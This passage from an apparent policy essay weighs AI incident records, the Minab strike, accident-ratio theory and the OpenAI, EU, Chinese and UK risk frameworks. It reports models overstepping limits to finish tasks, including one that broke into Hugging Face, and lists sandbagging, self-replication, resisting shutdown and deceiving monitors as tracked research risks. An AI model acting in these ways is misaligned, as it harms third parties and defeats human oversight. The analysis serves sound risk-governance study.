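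The later steps have no such examples. For a loss of control to become a catastrophe, a model would have to keep going after people noticed, hold on to the computers it needed, and cause enormous damage. In the disclosed cases, people regained control. There is also no evidence that the models' goal was independence from their developers. Working around an obstacle to finish a task serves a different goal, though it could be just as dangerous in a more capable system.

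The number of cases is hard to interpret too. Companies found them by looking through their own records, and a company that looks less carefully will have less to disclose. Anthropic's openness could make it seem more dangerous than a competitor that has published nothing.

#### The strike on Minab

The deadliest event of the year in which AI may have had a part was a military strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and US forces used Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

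AI's role in the strike remains disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November, described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

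Armed forces made similar errors before they had AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on faulty maps, and three people died. If old data was the whole cause at Minab, AI might have contributed nothing. It would be more worrying if AI let commanders choose targets faster than anyone could check them. If a process approves a thousand targets in a day, even a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong targets.

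The strike killed about 120 children, which is above the 50-death threshold used by both California and OpenAI's governance framework but far below a million. California's law, however, exempts lawful activity by the federal government. A mistaken strike could lead to a larger catastrophe if it drew a nuclear-armed state into a war. That did not happen here or after the strike in Belgrade, which killed citizens of a nuclear power. The case is a good reason to examine AI in targeting closely, but until investigators establish what the software contributed, it is poor evidence of how much risk AI adds.

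### From small accidents to large ones

Judging the risk of catastrophe from incidents like these means assuming that small accidents are related to large ones. Safety engineers have argued over that assumption for almost a century.

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, calculated from industrial accident reports that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. This ratio can be drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If accidents of every severity have the same causes, a factory can prevent the rare fatal ones by preventing the frequent small ones.

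Some large studies support a version of this. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) analysed safety records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, years with more non-fatal accidents tended to have fewer deaths. Some of the worst industrial disasters have also happened at sites with good records on minor injuries. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. But slips and falls have different causes from the overfilling of a fuel tower, which led to the explosion, so reducing those injuries had not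 made the explosion less likely.

Linda Bellamy (2015) offers a way to reconcile these findings, based on thousands of serious accidents in the Netherlands. Small accidents were informative about large ones of the same type, such as falls from a height or releases of a dangerous chemical. Each type had its own ratio, and some types were far deadlier than others. Combining them all in one triangle hid these differences. Heinrich's own ratio referred to accidents of the same kind.

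Applied to AI, Bellamy's approach would give some incidents much more weight than others. A model that sends a false tip to the police does much less damage than one that breaks into another company, but both may have overstepped a limit because their training rewarded finishing the task more than respecting the limit. Learning to prevent the first could help prevent the second, and perhaps something worse. If a hiring program marked down thousands more women, that would be unjust, but it wouldn't make an engineered pathogen any more likely.

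A broader version of Heinrich's argument is harder to dismiss. An AI company that is too rushed to test for bias may also be too rushed to test for dangerous abilities, so the two failures could share a cause in the company's management even though they have none in the software. Discrimination would then be a warning sign of extreme risk, though not a step towards it. Fixing the bias without changing how the company is run would remove the warning sign without reducing the risk.

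Ratios from one field don't necessarily hold in another, either. The database already contains many deaths, whereas Heinrich's figures, applied literally to 362 incidents in a year, would predict about one "major injury" from AI. Ratios from 1920s factories also can't be used to work out how many deaths go with one catastrophe.

### Years without a catastrophe

No AI incident so far has come close to killing a million people. This offers only limited reassurance, because general-purpose AI has been in wide use for only about four years. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be about a 66% chance of four years passing without one. If it were 50% a year, that chance would be about 6%.

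When harms are heavy-tailed, a few rare events cause most of the harm, and a short record usually misses them. AI systems also keep changing, so four years of observations don't all describe the same systems. The models of 2023 could not have broken into a well-defended network on their own, so the fact that they never did is no evidence about whether models that can do so will.

For extinction, a clean record is guaranteed. Nobody would be left to add the entry.

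The nuclear industry has long had the same difficulty, since serious reactor accidents are too rare for counts to be useful, but its regulators have found a partial solution. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines malfunctions at nuclear power stations and estimates how likely each was to damage the reactor core, given the safeguards that still worked. It treats a malfunction as a precursor to an accident if that chance was at least one in a million. This method ranks malfunctions by how close they came to disaster rather than by the damage they did.

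Ranking problems by catastrophic risk can give a very different order from counting incidents. Suppose 300 AI incidents each had a one in 100 million chance of leading to catastrophe, and a single escape from a test environment had a one in 10,000 chance. The escape would account for 97% of the total risk, even if it hurt nobody and many of the other incidents did serious harm.

Nuclear engineers can make such estimates because they know how a reactor's parts are connected and how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents, so the first estimates would be expert guesses. But investigators could already record which safeguards failed in each case and which one finally worked. In Philadelphia, the false tip did no damage because it ended up marked as spam, but detecting and reporting it took two months.

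## How companies and regulators choose which risks to put first

AI companies and regulators have to decide which risks to test for before anyone has worked out how close each incident came to disaster. Some have published their lists of risks and the rules they used to choose them. These documents show how organizations with budgets and legal duties separate risks that could lead to catastrophe from problems they leave to others.

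### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI published its selection rules in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The company "tracks" a capability, which means testing new models for it and preparing safeguards ahead of time, if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a chain of causes by which the most advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
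- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** there is a plausible scenario in which the harm reaches OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using only the tools available without the most advanced AI, for example those of 2021.
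- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would repair it.

Four of OpenAI's five criteria closely match those Meta published two months earlier, and OpenAI acknowledges Meta's influence. OpenAI added the fifth, "measurable", which matters a good deal for social problems.

OpenAI's "net new" test measures marginal risk against a baseline fixed at roughly 2021, so the company can't call a new model harmless just because a competitor's is nearly as capable.

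Three capabilities met OpenAI's criteria. For each, OpenAI defines a "High" level, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" level, at which it could create an unprecedented danger.

| Tracked capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
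| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Outdoes human research scientists, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

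A model at the High level needs tight security and, for biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified them.

Being on this list has had consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after one of its models broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, and that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it declared Astra the first model to reach Critical and judged its safeguards good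 enough for release.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

#### Capabilities that almost qualified

OpenAI put five other capabilities into "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels for them:

- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack without human direction
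- sandbagging, or performing differently on safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes a model copying itself, gaining resources and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that monitor the model
- help with nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI gives two main reasons for keeping capabilities here. Some pose dangers it doesn't yet understand well enough to measure, and others would do no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against a tracked risk. Nuclear weapons are a special case because much of the expertise needed to build one is secret, so OpenAI can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also notes that building one requires material and equipment that are very hard to get.

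A research category can include a near-term danger. The Hugging Face breach looks like an early case of long-range autonomy combined with hacking skill. OpenAI had warned in the framework that a model with both might get past the barriers and monitoring meant to contain it.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of the framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, but the second removed it. In the change log, OpenAI says it will now handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the same three measures.

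The company's explanation is that many of the challenges need solutions from society as a whole, and that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria. It doesn't say which criterion they fail, although it refers to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi finds this unconvincing. The old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Zvi agrees that society has to deal with many milder kinds of persuasion, but thinks no society could cope with a model that persuasive, even with advance warning. Zvi also argues that a company should start tracking a risk long before it becomes a problem.

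OpenAI could defend dropping the persuasion category on the grounds that it had no test linking persuasiveness to mass harm. But that would have justified moving persuasion to a research category, where OpenAI put several other capabilities with the same difficulty. A weaker defence is that no model is anywhere near the old Critical level, which is supported by the field experiment in which eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved people's opinions. This can't have been the reason for the decision, because OpenAI said in the same document that none of its models could yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity either, and it kept both of those categories.

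### How slower problems fare

OpenAI doesn't score social problems against its criteria, but its definitions are clear enough to try them on job loss, discrimination and manipulation.

| Criterion | Job loss | Discrimination | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Doubtful | Passes |
| Measurable | Fails | Fails | Doubtful |
| Severe | Passes on cost | Doubtful | Passes |
| Net new | Passes if the scale is large | Fails | Doubtful |
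| Instantaneous or irremediable | Fails, unless people lose power for good | Fails | Depends on the case |

**Job loss** can easily be expensive enough, since six million people losing $50,000 each would reach $300 billion, but it is hard to measure. A developer can test whether a model does an accountant's work, but not whether employers will dismiss accountants or whether those accountants will find other jobs. Ordinary unemployment also fails the last criterion, because it builds up over years and governments can do something about it. If AI replaced nearly everyone and people permanently lost their influence, the harm would be irremediable, and the "measurable" criterion would be the main obstacle.

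**Discrimination** most clearly fails the "net new" criterion, since the Dutch tax authority was already using its risk-scoring program in 2013, long before general-purpose AI. It is easy to measure whether a model treats two job applicants differently, but the measurability criterion requires a test that closely tracks the potential for thousands of deaths or enormous financial losses, and nobody has one for bias.

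**Manipulation** is the most borderline case. Yanagizawa-Drott's disputed estimate of about 50,000 deaths from Rwandan radio would be far above OpenAI's threshold, so propaganda can be severe. But the same case suggests that manipulation isn't new, since the organisers did it with a radio transmitter. It would be net new if AI let one person do what used to take a radio station. Experiments can measure persuasion, but their results are a poor guide to what happens elsewhere. A campaign that set off a massacre would meet the last criterion because the harm would be immediate, while a slow loss of trust in the news would meet it only if nobody could restore that trust.

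"Measurable" and "instantaneous" therefore both make slow harms less likely to qualify. But because the last criterion contains an "or", a harm that takes decades can still qualify if nobody can repair it. OpenAI included AI self-improvement partly on that basis, describing it as "potentially irremediable" because research might speed up so much that people could no longer keep track of new dangers.

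Self-improvement, like a breakdown of trust, is a risk factor that wouldn't kill anyone by itself, so OpenAI's criteria don't exclude indirect pathways altogether. In practice, though, a company can measure how fast its own research is going but has no comparable way to measure a country's trust in its institutions.

Requiring a measurement makes sense because a company that promises to stop when a risk becomes too high needs some way of telling when that is. Without one, managers could argue indefinitely about whether they had reached the limit. But the requirement also leads companies to prioritize the risks they know how to manage, which may not be the largest.

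### Other companies, and OpenAI's legal duties

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about manipulation. In September 2025 it added the risk to its Frontier Safety Framework and set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm.

Anthropic's approach has been closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic recognised the danger of highly persuasive models in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but thought the capability was too poorly understood for firm commitments. The February 2026 version concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and has no threshold for persuasion.

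These companies build similar models and can read the same research, so their disagreement shows how much borderline cases depend on judgement. None of the three has a threshold for job loss or discrimination.

OpenAI now has two frameworks that prioritize different risks. It wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. That framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. These make up much of what OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

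The four don't get equal treatment. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, and sorts models into three tiers of danger for each. For manipulation it calls its approach "exploratory" and describes no tiers. It argues that watching for influence operations after release works better than testing a model beforehand. (Most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory too, but they do exist.)

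Tests before release can't reveal much about whether a model will contribute to an influence campaign, because that depends on who uses it, how many accounts they have and whether anyone believes them. But monitoring after release only finds campaigns that have already begun, and it doesn't work on models that people download and run themselves.

OpenAI deals with several other social problems as matters of public policy. Its June 2026 agenda (OpenAI, 2026) lists the safety of its most advanced models under "Safety", deepfakes and the effects of AI on workers under "AI resilience in a changing world", and energy under a separate heading. This division is reasonable, since software filters can't retrain workers. It also means that the company's decision to release a model doesn't depend on how many jobs the model might replace.

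### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risks" in law and requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce them, but it gives little detail on how. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to provide that detail. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the main incentive to sign is that regulators will assume a company following the Code also complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it in some other way.

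Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* and expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Its first appendix begins with five types of risk from the EU AI Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any social problem fits under one of these, so the appendix then describes what makes a risk systemic.

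Three characteristics are essential:

- The risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread widely through the businesses and products that use the model.

Six others contribute without being required:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the number of people the model reaches.
- It can develop faster than anyone can respond.
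- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause a disproportionate amount of harm.

OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be either sudden or impossible to repair. In the EU, speed and irreversibility help classify a risk as systemic but aren't required, so a slow and reversible harm can still be systemic. The EU also lists chain reactions as a contributing characteristic, which covers indirect pathways.

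For many social problems, the hardest condition to meet is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. A company assessing discrimination would have to ask whether its newest model could discriminate in a way, or on a scale, that weaker ones couldn't. For most hiring software, the answer is probably no. A concentration of power that depended on replacing soldiers and officials with AI would meet the condition much more easily, because only very capable AI could do their jobs.

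#### What companies have to do about each risk

The appendix ends with four risks that every company following the Code must treat as systemic: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, the company has to write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also has to set measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

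OpenAI's published framework has no such tiers for manipulation, so it seems to fall short of this wording. The company calls the document a public summary, and the Commission's AI Office is entitled to see the full version, which may contain more.

Beyond the four compulsory risks, companies must list the risks the model might pose, using the five types and a long set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. They then study each risk's characteristics and sources and decide whether it is systemic. A systemic risk gets the same full analysis as the compulsory ones, except that the company may use another standard of acceptability if measurable tiers don't suit the risk. If the company decides that a risk isn't systemic, it has no further duties for that risk under this part of the Code.

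The table shows how OpenAI's two frameworks and the Code treat the seven problems.

| Problem | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, governance framework | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tracked, except nuclear and radiological | Covered | Compulsory |
| Loss of human control | Partly tracked, partly research | Covered | Compulsory |
| False information and manipulation | Not tracked | Manipulation covered, "exploratory" | Manipulation compulsory, false content an example |
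| Concentration of power | Not tracked | Not listed | An example |
| Job loss and inequality | Not tracked | Not listed | Not named; "economic security" is closest |
| Discrimination | Not tracked | Not listed | An example |
| Environmental burden | Not tracked | Not listed | An example |

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it, whereas the EU put manipulation on its Code's list first and then required companies to find a measure. This keeps an important risk from being dropped just because it is hard to test, but companies may respond with measures that don't mean very much.

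### The dispute over rights and democracy

The EU's main list of risks at first included discrimination. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank, follows the Code through its four drafts. The first named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second split the risks into two tiers and moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights into the lower one, "additional risks for consideration". The third, in March 2025, changed the lower tier's label to risks "for potential consideration", which sounded weaker still.

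The classification mattered because it carried heavy duties. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set two commitments for all makers of general-purpose models and 16 more for those whose models posed systemic risk.

Later that month, eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the law, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states, as well as members of four political groups from the centre-right to the Greens. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary, which they said they had never intended. They warned, for example, about what would happen if the maker of a widely used model adopted extreme political positions or helped a foreign government interfere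 in an election.

The Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide whether it falls under the strict rules. The drafters used capability again to decide which risks counted. The negotiators argued that this was legally wrong, because once a model falls under the strict rules, its maker has to deal with all the serious risks it poses, including those that have nothing to do with unusual capabilities.

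The drafters relied on the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs called this requirement the core of the definition. They were mainly arguing that the rules should cover only a few companies, but the same reasoning explains why they didn't make every risk to rights compulsory.

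The definition's wording favours the drafters. The negotiators can point to the Act's introductory text, which gives harmful bias, discrimination and threats to democratic values as examples of systemic risk. EU courts use such introductions to interpret a law but don't let them override its articles. The most natural way to reconcile the definition with the introduction is to say that discrimination can be a systemic risk when it results from capabilities found only in the most advanced models. That reading would include some of the cases that worried the negotiators and leave out many others.

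#### What the final text changed

The final Code dropped the optional tier. Companies must now consider all five types of risk, though they still decide which of the additional risks are systemic. Torchio and Goodger welcome the change as the end of the hierarchy among risks.

The final version of the Code doesn't seem to treat all risks alike. A company can conclude that discrimination, unlike cyberattacks, is outside its duties. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add discrimination to the Code's list of systemic risks when it revises the text, by 2027 at the latest, which would be unnecessary if the Code already treated all risks alike.

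Outsiders may also find it hard to check these decisions. CSET points out that companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a company decided that its model posed no systemic risk of discrimination, the AI Office could read its reasoning but the public might not be able to. Companies also set their own acceptable level of risk, but they have to do so in advance, so they can't simply raise it to release a model that has done badly.

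### From a list to enforcement

Companies that signed the Code meet the Commission regularly to discuss how to apply it. They must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but it is poorly defined, so participants at one meeting tried to settle what companies should test for. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, from the civil-society digital policy project CADE, describes a discussion of realistic scenarios involving chatbots, other applications and AI-generated content that spreads widely. The participants also considered combining the companies' forecasts of when models will reach more dangerous levels.

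This work could provide part of what OpenAI says is missing. If companies agree on a few scenarios, they can design tests for them and compare results. They will still have to show that a model that manipulates people in a test would also do so in an election.

The next meeting, on July 17, 2026, dealt with a different weakness. Some companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI's clause applies only if the company confirms what the competitor has done, judges that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with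 appropriate safeguards.

These clauses judge marginal risk one company at a time, so every company could justify lowering its standards by citing the others. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor limits this, but standards could still fall in small steps.

The Commission has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

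These powers make it riskier for a company to leave a problem off its list, because the Commission can disagree. They will matter less if the Commission has too few people to check. In 2025 the Code's chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments in AI.

The first cases seem unlikely to settle the argument about rights, because the Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI concern cyberattacks and loss of control, which are both compulsory risks.

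### China and the United Kingdom

China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists far more risks together. A national committee for cybersecurity standards published it in September 2024 as guidance for developers, users and regulators. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased data or models that nobody can explain, and those that come from how people use the technology. Under the single heading of ethics, it lists worse discrimination, disruption of employment and education, and the possibility of AI one day seizing control from humans.

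A second version, from September 2025, added a way to grade risks by how capable the AI is, where people use it and on what scale. A widely used system with modest abilities can get a high grade, whereas it would probably never be considered under OpenAI's criteria.

The Chinese approach avoids suggesting that discrimination or job loss is someone else's concern. But it gives a developer with one spare month and a list of dozens of risks little guidance on where to start. The framework also isn't binding, and many of China's enforceable rules deal with the content AI services produce.

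The British government assesses sudden and slow risks separately. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, meaning emergencies such as a pandemic or an attack on the electricity grid, and compares them by likelihood and impact. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that wears down the economy, communities or national security. It published an analysis of chronic risks in July 2025.

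Keeping two lists is a useful answer to the problem with "instantaneous", because slow harms are no longer judged on a scale designed for terrorist attacks and left out when they score lower. But AI fits awkwardly on either list. An AI-assisted cyberattack would be sudden, mass job loss would be slow, and Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse begins as a chronic problem and ends as an acute one. Having two lists also leaves open how a government should divide its money between them.

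### Reading a gap in a list

The American and European lists agree on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This makes regulation easier, because a company can run one set of tests for several governments. But the agreement is weaker evidence about danger than it looks, because their writers borrowed from one another, and four documents that name the same risk may contain only one or two independent judgements. OpenAI drew on Meta's criteria, the drafters of the EU Code took international approaches into account, and OpenAI's governance framework repeats parts of the Code's definitions almost word for word.

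Lobbying also affects these choices. Torchio and Goodger report that large companies opposed strict rules on risk, that some threatened not to sign, and that industry had privileged access to the Commission during the drafting. If a problem is missing from the final text, readers can't tell whether experts thought it minor or somebody argued successfully that dealing with it would cost too much.

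A problem left off a list of priority risks may still be dangerous. OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons off its tracked list because they are hard to study, not because it thinks they are harmless. Likewise, the absence of gradual disempowerment from a list doesn't mean that it is safe.

A gap can also arise because different laws cover different risks. The EU's Code doesn't require companies to assess the risk of discrimination, but European equality and data-protection laws apply to it, and the AI Act separately treats hiring software as a high-risk use. Someone who read only the Code would greatly underestimate how much the EU cares about discrimination.

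Concentration of power is the omission that deserves the most suspicion in a company's own risk framework. A few people with sole access to a company's strongest model could use it to stage a coup. The risk categories OpenAI tracks cover misuse by criminals and harmful actions by the models themselves, but not misuse by the company's own leaders. Those leaders also make the final decision on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, although a board committee oversees them.

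## Whether attention to extreme risk crowds out other problems

Critics of the AI industry argue that talk of human extinction takes public concern, money, staff or legislators' time away from the harms AI already causes. Unlike the moral case for putting present harm first, this is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

The crowding-out claim is true of a resource only if work on present harms gets less of it than it would have without the talk of extinction. A smaller share isn't enough. A hypothetical foundation spends $100 million a year on AI, including $60 million on present harms. Out of fear of extinction, it then doubles its budget and spends 40% of the new total on present harms. The share for present harms falls from 60% to 40%, but the amount rises from $60 million to $80 million.

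Even if attention to extreme risk does take resources from other problems, that loss might be justified if the risk were large enough. Anyone who thinks the risk is negligible will see all the money spent on it as wasted, so arguments about distraction are often really about how big the risk is.

### The complaint from 2023 to 2026

The claim that attention to extreme risk crowds out other problems became common in 2023, when many AI scientists and executives began warning publicly of extinction. *Nature*'s editors, whom Price quotes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

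In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained how attention to extreme risk could crowd out other problems. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can't study every danger, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so attention tends to gather on one subject. Richards and colleagues concluded that making extinction a global priority would draw effort away from problems such as biased decisions, privacy and AI's effect on workers. They wanted research on extinction to continue, but at a lower priority than these problems.

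Critics repeated the complaint in September 2026, after a former Anthropic employee's warning about extinction received heavy news coverage. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, names fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes as dangers that urgently need laws. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is more concerned about data centres and military AI. In November the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick made a milder version of the argument to Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse, but also wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them.

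Some critics accuse AI companies of benefiting from fear of extreme risk. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's view that the result is "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) similarly argues that policymakers are falling for Big Tech's own story. Ball, however, believes that many of the people giving the warnings are sincere, and Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argues that companies can exaggerate AI's power while the dangers are still real. Motives don't settle whether the warnings crowd out other problems, because a warning may or may not take up a parliament's time, whether or not it is sincere.

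### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim as it applies to public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as an existential threat, another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

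In Study 1, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three measures in Study 3.

The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the average rating. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

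| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, but didn't consistently lower their concern about present harms. In Study 3, people also generally rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

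Only the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 fits the distraction claim, and it was not significant after the correction (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. But everyone in Study 3 was American, so British readers might still react differently.

Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is hard to explain if they were picturing extinction. Ratings on a ten-point scale may therefore be a poor guide to how people would choose between the two.

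The experiments also didn't test the other parts of the claim. Participants read five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also rate every problem highly, whereas a minister with a fixed budget has to choose. Hoes was suitably modest in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

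No replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk to see how their views of existential risk changed, but it did not examine whether they became less worried about other harms.

### Money and laws

Present harms don't seem to have lost attention or money in the months after the warnings of spring 2023. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose, and several prominent critics of the industry gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present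 harms, though they gave no timetable.

The evidence from governments is more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 fits the critics' claim better, because three of its four roundtables on risk concerned extreme dangers and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to problems such as bias.

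None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had just made people more interested in AI in general, and present harms might have gained even more attention if extinction had not been in the news. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so some of this money may reflect earlier decisions. Comparable figures for 2026 are hard to find.

### The renaming of Britain's institute

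The institutional change that best fits the critics' claim happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, which now tests models on simulated company networks. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government renamed it on February 14, 2025. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

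Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the AI Security Institute's work wouldn't change. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he described security risks as the priorities its staff had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. He could not tell whether the government still had a plan for harms such as bias.

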